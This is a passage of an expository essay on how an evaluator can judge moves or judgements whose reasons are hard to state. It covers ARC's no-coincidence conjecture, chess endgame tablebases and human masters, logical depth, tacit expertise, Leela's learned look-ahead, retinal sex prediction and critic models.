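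The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this as a precise conjecture about circuits. The center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, had formulated the conjecture in 2023.

A reversible circuit scrambles a string of bits through many small gates, each of which could also run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit on 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which reads C and a string π, such that:

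- whenever P(C) is true, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

P(C) would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit without structure. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

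(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

With n = 20, there are about a trillion such inputs, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting, so about a million should hit. The chance of no hits is about one in 10^455,000. The center's suggested method for drawing random circuits allows fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits at this size, so luck alone should not produce even one with the property.

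Yet such circuits exist. One flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. That sentence is a complete reason why the circuit has the property. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a reason of polynomial length.

V's task is easier than a proof checker's because V may accept some circuits for which P(C) is false. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. Only 2^n inputs matter, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of making P(C) false, so P(C) is true with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept that structure as a reason for P(C) because it will sometimes be why P(C) is true.

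This leniency separates the conjecture from a much less plausible one. Showing that P(C) is false takes one counterexample, but showing that it is true means ruling out all 2^(2n) inputs, which is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. If V could never wrongly accept any circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the center's researchers say they don't believe NP = coNP. They argue that requiring 99% is very different from requiring 100% because nearly all random circuits look random. V can flag anything odd, such as an unusual mix of gates, and still flag no more than 1% of random circuits.

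Suppose a fast program chooses White's moves in a game, and its input is the list of Black's replies. The claim "no list of replies beats this program" has the same form as P(C), the claim that no input gives a forbidden output. Fixing White's program removes the alternation between "there is a move" and "for every reply" that makes Geography so hard, and leaves a single "for every" over lists of replies.

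### Progress and criticism

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in the field. This is because if NP and coNP were equal, P(C) would have short certificates and the conjecture would be true. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

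There is little evidence for it. The center's researchers generated small reversible circuits with the property, and each time the reason was obvious on inspection, but a small circuit has little room for a reason that is hard to find. They also proved a version for networks of points with far more triangles than chance would produce. A checker with too little time to count the triangles can still confirm the excess from a short hint. The researchers called the reason for the excess relatively uninteresting and moved on to circuits because networks were too simple a setting.

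One critic in the same discussion argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, with no shorter explanation than "we checked it and its true". The reply was that the principle doesn't apply to ordinary accidents. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of some feature, about ten will have it for no reason. The conjecture concerns a property so improbable that no circuit should have it by chance. This answers the examples of arbitrary truths, but it doesn't show that the reason, when there is one, must be short.

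Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, doubts this. He suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". He and his student John Dunbar have worked on restating the question for neural networks, where the unlikely property is that no input makes every output negative. The question makes sense only if a random network's outputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, show that for very wide networks this depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. It has to average zero over normally distributed inputs. The function tanh does, but the widely used ReLU does so only after it is shifted down. They call this a first step towards understanding the conjecture for neural networks,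 and it doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, they explain, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

In the later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure behind a surprising behaviour, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He also considers whether a network's structure could be deliberately hidden. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so that no one can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm that way, inspecting them after training would be hopeless, so the center wants to watch the structure form during training.

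Even if the conjecture is true, it might not help someone grade moves. A single correct move is not an outrageous coincidence, because if three of 35 legal moves win, a random choice wins about one time in twelve. The conjecture is much more likely to apply to a program that finds winning moves in thousands of positions, but then the reason would concern the program and not any particular move. The reason could also be very long. The center expects π to be roughly as long as the description of the circuit, which would mean billions of symbols for a large neural network, and it doesn't expect people to understand π.

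A reason can also be short but take too long to use. In principle, a small program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines everything about AlphaZero. But an evaluator would have to repeat the training to find out from this program what AlphaZero would play. The center's researcher suggests supplementing the small program with a series of longer, faster ones, though he describes this part of the work as half-baked.

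## Chess endgame tables: perfect moves that experts could not follow

Chess with only a few pieces left is simple enough that computers have worked out the value of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Tables called tablebases give a best move for each one. Anyone can therefore check whether a move in these positions is right, which nobody can do with certainty for AlphaGo's move 37. Researchers use tablebases to measure neural networks, and have also used them to test how well human experts cope with perfect play.

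### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a tablebase from the end of the game. For a given set of pieces, it lists every legal arrangement twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It gives a 0 to each position where Black is in checkmate, and a 1 to each position where White can move to a 0. Then it marks as won for White each position where Black has to move and every legal move leads to a position already marked as won for White. It repeats the last two steps, getting further from mate each time, until a pass adds nothing new. It does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the tables for those endings have to exist first.

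Write d for the number of moves White still needs to force mate. Then:

- if Black is in checkmate, d = 0;
- if White is to move, d is 1 plus the smallest d that any White move leads to;
- if Black is to move, d is the largest d that any Black move leads to.

For example, suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, and Black has only a king on c8. White moves the king to c6. Black can now move only to b8 or d8, and White then mates with the queen on b7 or d7, respectively. Both positions before the mating move have d = 1, so the position with Black to move also has d = 1, and the starting position has d = 2.

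These rules let an evaluator check each entry locally, by listing the legal moves, usually a few dozen at most, and looking at the entries they lead to. The Chomp table works the same way, but a Chomp bar shrinks with every bite, whereas chess positions can repeat. Because of this, a chess table that held only the labels "won", "drawn" and "lost" could be consistent but wrong. For example, checkmate is impossible with king and bishop against king, yet someone could label almost every position a win for White, and the labels would agree with each other because White could always move from one "won" position to another. The numbers prevent this because a winning move has to lead towards a smaller number, and whole numbers can't keep falling without reaching 0, which is mate. If every entry passes its local test, the whole table is correct.

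If the program that builds a table and the program that checks it contain the same error about how a piece moves, the check will not reveal it. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, wrote that the only known way to validate a table was to compare it with another one built from scratch. Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain, used chess endings to study how people and machines could share knowledge. His group built its own table for queen against two bishops, with about a hundred million positions. When the group moved its software to a new machine, it took five months to debug discrepancies between the two systems.

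Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes in their most compact form. One computer testing a million positions a second would need more than 13 years to test them all, although many computers could share the work.

The eight-piece set is far from complete, and Lichess says the full set is "not on the horizon". Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial version, which the physicist Marc Bourzutschky computed and Niklas Fiekas helped him put online, starting in 2025. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until a capture happens, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position whose value is already known, so the program does not first have to solve many other eight-piece endings. The partial tables fill 63 tebibytes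 and hold about 500 trillion positions. That is only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but it includes about half of those players reach in practice.

### Wins that take hundreds of moves

The longest forced wins are much longer than most people expected before the tables existed.

| Pieces | Positions | Longest known forced win |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 115 moves |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 262 moves |
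| 7 | 424 trillion | 549 moves |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 584 moves (endings without pawns only) |

The last figure isn't quite comparable with the others. ChessBase (2022) reports that Bourzutschky prefers to count moves to conversion, meaning to mate or to a capture or promotion that leaves a simpler win. The seven-piece record by that method is 517, and the 584 seems to be the same kind of count. He objects to counting moves to mate because easy early moves can inflate the total. In the 549-move win, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and only then does the difficult ending start. All of these counts ignore the fifty-move rule, so most of the moves would be useless in a tournament.

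Another ChessBase (2022) article describes a position where White is ahead in material and has a pawn two squares from promotion. In the table's solution, White's king walks round behind the pawns to h6 and then down the board to f2. After 129 moves it goes back through h6 and f8 to the queen's side, where threats of mate win Black's bishop at move 273. A player told that White wins would look for a way to promote the pawn instead. A grandmaster could probably explain most of the king moves no better than a beginner could.

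Michie and Hayes-Michie sent each of thirteen grandmasters a solution of maximum length for queen against two bishops and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michie's group thought the complexity had awed the grandmasters. The three requests for privacy support that interpretation better than the ten missing replies do, since busy people ignore letters for other reasons too.

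Computed wins of this kind also turn up in ordinary games. In a game from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship, Black had a forced mate in 370 moves, and only one move, rook to a2, kept the win. According to ChessBase, a modern engine with access to the six-piece tables picked that move within a minute on a laptop but rated Black only slightly better, so it chose the right move without having found the win.

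IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) searched an archive of Irish games and found 4,642 with at least one position from the new eight-piece tables, either in the game or in an annotated variation. Many were trivial, but a 1980 game between Louis Roos and Anthony McCarthy, played in a team event that IRLchess calls very strong, was not. White was two pawns up, but the position was a draw. On move 43 McCarthy moved his rook to h4, which loses, when three other moves would have drawn. Roos replied with a king move that made the position a draw again, when the only winning move was rook to c5. An evaluator without the table would have had to notice that the position's value changed twice in two consecutive moves.

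### Experts against the table

The best-known tests with human players use the ending of queen against rook. Before computers, players considered it a routine win for the queen, and a master could expect to beat any human defender. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the ending as a table of about 4 million positions, which let a program defend perfectly with the rook.

Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, quote Michie's account of Thompson bringing the table to a conference in Toronto in 1977. The organisers invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to show how the queen wins. They tried many times and failed. They then wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not explain them, and the program could not provide an explanation because its table contained only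 a best move for each position.

Thompson also challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) dates the match to 1977, while ChessBase dates it to 1978. Browne played the side with the queen, starting from one of the hardest positions in the table, 31 moves from a win against perfect defence. He had two hours and 50 moves, so he could waste 19 moves and still win.

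In the first game, 12 of Browne's 45 moves were mistakes, meaning that a faster win was available. They wasted 23 moves in total. By move 33 he had wasted 20 and could no longer win within 50. After a week of intensive preparation, he tried again from essentially the same position, rotated on the board. He again made 12 mistakes, which wasted 19 moves, and he won on move 50.

The week may have helped Browne less than the result suggests. Jansen found that the two games went similarly until about move 31, and thought Browne was perhaps slightly lucky to find a repeating pattern that led straight to the win. Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, fitted a model of an imperfect player to Browne's moves and got similar skill levels for both games. He also found that the computer, Belle, had made Browne's task slightly easier, apparently by choosing at random among defences that held out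 equally long. In his model, better choices would have gained Belle about 0.3 of a move, which might have been enough for a second draw.

None of Browne's mistakes gave up the win. Jansen found the same in 24 master games that had reached this ending. The players with the queen made 245 moves. Of these, 79 were slower than necessary, wasting 177 moves in total, but none let the opponent force a draw. The masters' play was perfect by the standard of preserving the position's value, but it was slow enough to be poor. They lost an average of 0.72 of a move for every move they made, which leaves a net gain of 0.28 against a perfect defender. Over 50 moves that adds up to 14, so an average master could expect to win only from positions 14 moves deep or less.

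Masters had thought the ending easy because they had only played it against each other. The defenders in those 24 games wasted 0.83 of a move per turn, slightly more than the attackers did, so the side with the queen won a little faster than it would have with perfect play on both sides. Experts can become confident in a method because their opponents' mistakes let it succeed.

The errors also cluster at middle distances from the win. With fewer than about eight moves to go, masters could calculate to the end and made few mistakes. Far from the end, general advice such as bringing the king away from the edge was often enough, and more than one move was usually best. From roughly 7 to 15 moves away, the advice helped little and the calculation was too long. At that distance, the masters' mistakes lost about as much ground as their moves gained, or more. Two master-level players who started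 12 moves from the win without preparation got further from it by about half a move per turn. Jansen also checked the analysis in endgame books, which was mostly right for short wins but went wrong in the few longer ones.

These tests required players to find moves. Approving a move is easier, and a master who couldn't have found one of the table's moves might still have accepted it once it was on the board. But an evaluator who grades such moves by inspection must also rely on calculation and general advice, and both will fall short in the same positions.

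### Winning without playing perfectly

A player who only preserves the value of a winning position may never win it. With a queen against a rook, for example, a player can shuffle the queen between safe squares until the game is drawn under the rules. Each of those moves keeps the theoretical win without bringing it closer, so an evaluator who approved every move that preserved the value would approve them all. To win, the player also needs some measure of progress. The table provides an exact measure, d, but a person may manage with a much cruder one.

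In the mid-1980s, the British endgame expert John Roycroft studied the ending of two bishops against a knight to see how well a person could learn it, and later took a test of how well he could play it. Textbooks had treated this ending as generally drawn until Thompson's tables showed that the bishops win from most positions. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that Roycroft couldn't master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". Because of this result, Michie's group moved on to queen against two bishops, which they expected people to find even harder to understand.

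Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists in Ljubljana, took a more systematic approach to another ending, bishop and knight against a lone king. White can always force mate within 33 moves, except in a few positions where White loses a piece at once or Black is stalemated, but club players often fail to do it. A chess expert explained why particular moves were good, and a learning program turned the explanations into general rules and looked for positions where they failed. The expert then refined them, which produced a ranked list of goals with mate at the top. Lower goals include shrinking the area open to Black's king and driving the king towards a corner of the bishop's colour, the only kind of corner where White can force mate. The player looks for a way to reach the highest goal within a few moves and, if there isn't one, tries the next. Chess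 teachers who examined the list found it suitable for their pupils.

The list works because it allows slower wins. The win takes at most 33 moves and 50 are allowed, so a player can waste 17 even from the worst starting position. Many moves are then good enough, and a rule only has to pick out one of them. A rule for the fastest win has to hit the exact minimum every time, which can depend on details such as whether a knight reaches a square one move too late. So there may be short rules for winning even where nobody has found any for winning as fast as possible. A grader who counts only the table's fastest move as correct will mark down much of what the Ljubljana list recommends.

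How much the rule can do also depends on the number of spare moves. Browne started with 19 and needed all of them. In an ending where the fastest win takes 49 moves, a rule that wastes two moves fails.

### The human window

Van Emden and Vellino use queen against rook to explain a general lesson that Michie drew from these endings. A computer can be programmed to play the ending perfectly in very different ways. At one extreme, the program contains only the rules of chess and searches every continuation to the end. A person can easily check that such a program is correct but can't carry it out by hand, because people can't keep more than a few layers of moves and replies in memory. At the other extreme, the program looks up the position in a table. Anyone could do the same with a printed copy. The queen-against-rook table would fill 10,000 pages at 400 entries a page, but finding a position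 would be no harder than finding a name in a telephone directory. The reader would learn which move to play but not its purpose.

Some programs fall between the two, mixing memory with calculation. One kind groups positions that share some feature and attaches a move to each group. Another splits the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only as far as the next goal. Michie used the term "human window" for the region where people can both understand a program and execute it. He thought that designers should first find out whether a task has such a window, then design the system to fit inside it.

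Dividing a win into stages reduces the number of lines a player has to consider at once. Suppose a win takes 30 moves and the defender has three replies each time. A direct proof has 3^30 lines, about 200 trillion. If the win breaks into six stages of five moves, the player never has to consider more than 3^5 = 243 lines at once. An evaluator can check a move by confirming that it reaches the next goal in all of these lines. For this check to prove that the move wins, every position that meets the goal must itself be won. Someone has to prove that separately, but only once, as with Bouton's theorem for Nim.

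Van Emden and Vellino say that a program of this kind for queen against rook runs quickly on a cheap laptop. A person still might not be able to use its rules at the board, and the masters' trouble in the middle of the ending suggests that the right stages aren't obvious. Some tasks may have no window. Michie suspected that no human concepts were adequate for queen against two bishops, and he hoped that machines could invent adequate ones and teach them to people.

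Michie's concern was practical, and his main example came from a steel mill. In the 1970s the Dutch company Hoogovens automated a mill that rolled hot slabs into thin sheet. Each roller in the series runs faster than the last, and a small error in speed can stop the whole line at great expense. Human operators ran the mill at first, and then a computer replaced them, but neither did well enough for the company. The company then kept the computer in charge, but had the operators watch it and let them override it if they suspected a fault.

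The mill's operators couldn't understand what the computer-controlled line was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the system was working as intended. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when it was going wrong. Van Emden and Vellino got the story through a 1977 magazine article, so it is an anecdote, not a measured result. But any evaluator who has to approve steps without understanding them faces the same problem, because becoming more trusting or more suspicious affects good and bad steps alike. Berliner and Day could safely trust Thompson's table because its moves were always right, whereas the mill's controller was only usually right and its operators couldn't tell when it was wrong.

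### Are the table's moves brute facts?

The moves of a 273-move win can seem like brute facts, meaning facts with no reason behind them. The king has to go to f2 and back, and the only available explanation seems to be that the table lists those moves.

A tablebase can be compressed into a short program, unlike a typical list of coin tosses, which no program much shorter than the list can reproduce. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that a program containing the rules of chess and a full search needs about ten thousand bytes. Run on every seven-piece position in turn, a program of about that size could in principle regenerate 18.4 terabytes of tables, nearly two billion times its own length. Every entry has a reason, because it follows from the rules. But the short program is slow. ChessBase reports that even with the much faster backward method, a single combination of eight pieces could take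 days on a workstation with 1.5 terabytes of memory, and there are 4,795 combinations. At two days each, they would take about 26 years on one machine.

The physicist Charles Bennett gave this combination a name in 1988. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints a string x. In its simplest form, the *logical depth* of x is

D(x) = the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than K(x),

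where s is a small allowance. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow as well. Their shortest program simply contains them, and printing them takes no time. A deep string has a short description that takes a long time to unfold. One of Bennett's examples is an almanac of the positions of the Moon and planets. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and a set of starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating them.

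A tablebase is like an almanac for chess endings. Nobody has proved that the large ones are deep, because a short, fast rule for seven-piece endings might exist. Endgame scholars and programmers have not found one in decades of work. The evidence for depth is much stronger for the whole set of endings than for each one individually, since some, like bishop and knight against king, have at least a usable rule for winning.

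Depth is less of an obstacle to an evaluator than randomness would be, because other people can do the computing in advance. Someone who has tested the seven-piece table, or trusts those who did, can check a move in a second by looking it up. But the table can't be used to check moves in positions with eight pieces.

Depth is a property of the whole table, not of a single entry. The string "rook to a2" is about as shallow as a string can be, since a program can just print it. The long computation is needed to derive the move from the rules of chess. Checkers is another example of a short answer that took a long computation to reach. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved the game, after computing on and off since 1989. They built tables for every position with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the opening until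 every line they needed reached a position in the tables or the end of the game. The search took about 10^14 calculations and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

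## Steps that rest on learned intuition

Most decisions can't be looked up in a table. Nurses, chess players and neural networks make them using judgement learned from many earlier cases, and often nobody can say what a particular judgement is based on. An evaluator grading such a step needs to know whether it has a reason that nobody has yet put into words and, if it doesn't, whether the source of the judgement should be trusted without one.

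### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this ability tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was that most people can recognise a friend's face among thousands of strangers but can't list the features they go by. Polanyi added that the police could get some of this knowledge from witnesses by letting them pick noses, mouths and other features from a collection of pictures. The witnesses still couldn't say how they matched the pictures to the face they remembered.

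Experts who can't explain a judgment may still have reasons that can be put into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. By questioning them in detail about specific cases, researchers identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, and new nurses now learn them in a training programme.

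Sometimes the useful part of an intuition is surprisingly small. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, with one weight for each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians were inconsistent. The parts of the clinicians' judgements that the formulas didn't capture reduced accuracy on average.

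William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated in 1973 that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, enough to fill one or two thousand pages at 50 to a page. A single move may depend on only a few of these patterns, but the master doesn't know which, and a list of them wouldn't show which one matters most in a given position.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to the subject from opposite sides. Klein had studied fireground commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined how it would play out, and acted if they saw no problem. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless,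 but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that cues available at the time predict what will happen, and the person needs enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Feeling confident does not make up for lacking either. Detecting infections in newborns meets both conditions, because the infections produce early signs and test results arrive soon afterwards. Long-term political forecasting meets neither.

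Choosing between research proposals is a harder case to classify, because feedback takes months or years and most rejected proposals never get any. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, working alone at first. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

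The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Agreement with people outside the pair rose to 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but was 49% over all the revised judgements. Baig and colleagues built their final test from confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, and reported 77% agreement on those. That figure covers only the clearest cases, and it measures agreement rather than whether the preferred project would have worked better.

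The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers made different factual predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Feedback would settle those disagreements, but the researchers didn't have it. The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. The other models' scores were all within the range that guessing could produce. If a developer trained a system on one such expert's approval, the grades would partly depend on which expert gave them.

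### How strong networks are without search

Go and chess meet both conditions unusually well. The rules never change, every game has a result, and a program can play millions of games. We can therefore test how good intuition gets in nearly ideal conditions by switching off the program's search.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned from self-play alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185. The network alone, relying on learned intuition to play the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. On that scale, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But it was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui 5–0 two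 years earlier using both a network and search, on 176 graphics processors.

Chess networks have made similar progress. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network for Leela Chess Zero. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2,374 without search and 2,466 when it looked one move ahead by scoring the position after every legal move. With full search, versions of Leela using this kind of network won several tournaments ahead of Stockfish, which experts generally consider the strongest engine.

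Researchers often call networks like these "grandmaster-level". Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the label in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs. One earlier network was rated 2,895 against people online but 2,299 against other engines. Nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments.

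Miłosz and colleagues also tested the same network, again without search, on forced mates of different lengths. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. Longer mates are harder partly because they require more correct moves, and one wrong move fails the puzzle. But a player who finds the first move of a mate in five has a mate in four left, so if those positions are typical, the network finds the first move only about three times in four (58 divided by 77). Intuition becomes a worse substitute for search as the tree behind a move gets larger.

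Tablebases allow a stricter test. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) had an earlier version of Leela choose a move in every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the position's value. In the table, "search" means 400 simulations per move.

| Four-piece ending | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with search |
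|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

In the three-piece endings, the network alone made five mistakes, and search removed them all. Including these endings, the network alone erred about once in 435 positions and the full program about once in 29,000. An early, barely trained version of the network erred about once in ten positions alone and once in 120 with search. So the well-trained network without search was more accurate than the early one with it.

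Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by the length of the mate and found that the network made mistakes more often at lengths that few positions have. This pattern resembles the second condition for human experts, enough practice, although they did not count how often such positions had come up in training.

Search can also make a decision worse, because it relies on the network's estimates of who is winning. In one position, the network's first choice was a pawn move that wins. With up to 1,600 simulations, the program switched to a king move that only draws, because the network slightly overrated the resulting position. The program settled on the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations.

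### Is intuition partly stored search?

AlphaGo Zero's network learns the conclusions of its searches but not the lines of play that led to them. During self-play, the network gives initial move probabilities, and a search of 1,600 simulations produces a second set based on how often it tried each move. The second set usually favours stronger moves, and training adjusts the network to bring its initial probabilities closer to it. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and produces better ones still, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. Eventually the network can immediately approximate a result that used to require a search, but an evaluator can't recover the lines behind that result by querying the network.

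Second, the network may do some looking ahead while choosing a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in one of Leela's networks. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

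In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. Nothing happens on h4 until White's second move, so if the network plans that far, its values for h4 should matter when it chooses the first move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the values for one square into the run on the real board, and measured the change in its output. Across the puzzles, doing this at the square of the player's second move was enough to cut a 50% probability for the right first move to 13%, while most other squares had far less effect.

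They also found one component that often passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this component to zero noticeably lowered the probability of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles, though the network has about 1.5 million numbers of that kind. Finally, they trained a simple model to predict the player's second move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used the values from an untrained network.

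Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) complicate this in a later paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at some middle layer but not at the end. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the late layers had shifted towards safer moves, and 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a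 late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had lost.

The last layer, where most of the solutions disappear, also raises the network's overall rating from 1,670 to 2,268. Its caution helps in most positions but hurts in some where the right move looks reckless.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler failure in a newer Leela network. White could give mate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and a slower pawn capture 36%. The researchers traced this to features that put too much weight on defending a pawn on g2, which no longer matters once the game is over. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm the mate from the board, so the mating move had a short reason even though the network rated another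 move higher.

Even where the network looks ahead, researchers have found traces of only a few lines of play, while a proof has to answer every defence, so this evidence does not amount to a certificate. It does mean that intuition alone is a poor explanation for at least some of the network's moves.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Outside games, networks sometimes find cues that specialists didn't know existed. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google and its sister company Verily trained a network to predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, using data from about 284,000 patients. The network also learned to predict sex, and when given one man's photograph and one woman's, it correctly identified which was which 97% of the time. Eye specialists can't tell sex from these photographs and had never had a reason to try, so they didn't know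 how the network did it.

The network's answers were easy to check against the sex listed in each patient's hospital records, but explaining them took longer. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues found that a similar network was right for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. The difference suggested that the network was using some feature near the fovea, but didn't show which one.

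In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own neural network, studied images that highlighted the regions it relied on, and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine held up on new photographs, and five of those held up again on a third set. In men, the blood vessels have a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, they cover more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic nerve is darker. The team then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level and did significantly better after the training.

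The judgement that looked inexplicable in 2018 had some explanation, and part of it fits in a sentence. That sentence doesn't prove the judgement correct for any one photograph, since plenty of women have long retinal vessels. No one showed that the five signs account for all of the network's accuracy, and some of it may come from many cues that are each too weak to be worth teaching.

### Detecting a flaw without describing it

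A grader may also have tacit knowledge. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries and other short answers. People who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. But even the largest models were better at telling a good answer from a bad one than at writing a criticism that would let a person see the difference. They appeared to have relevant knowledge that they could not, or did not, put into a criticism.

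Those models are now several generations old, and their successors describe flaws much better. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer code. For naturally occurring errors in a model's code, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those written by paid humans 63% of the time. But it also described bugs that weren't there. These results show that models can learn to write useful criticisms, but not whether the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured has closed.

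A 2025 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, though for facts rather than flaws. They asked small open models factual questions and compared two ways of ranking possible answers, one using the models' outputs and one using their internal values. The internal values separated right answers from wrong ones better, by an average of 40% in relative terms. So researchers can read some knowledge from a model's internal values that never reaches its output.

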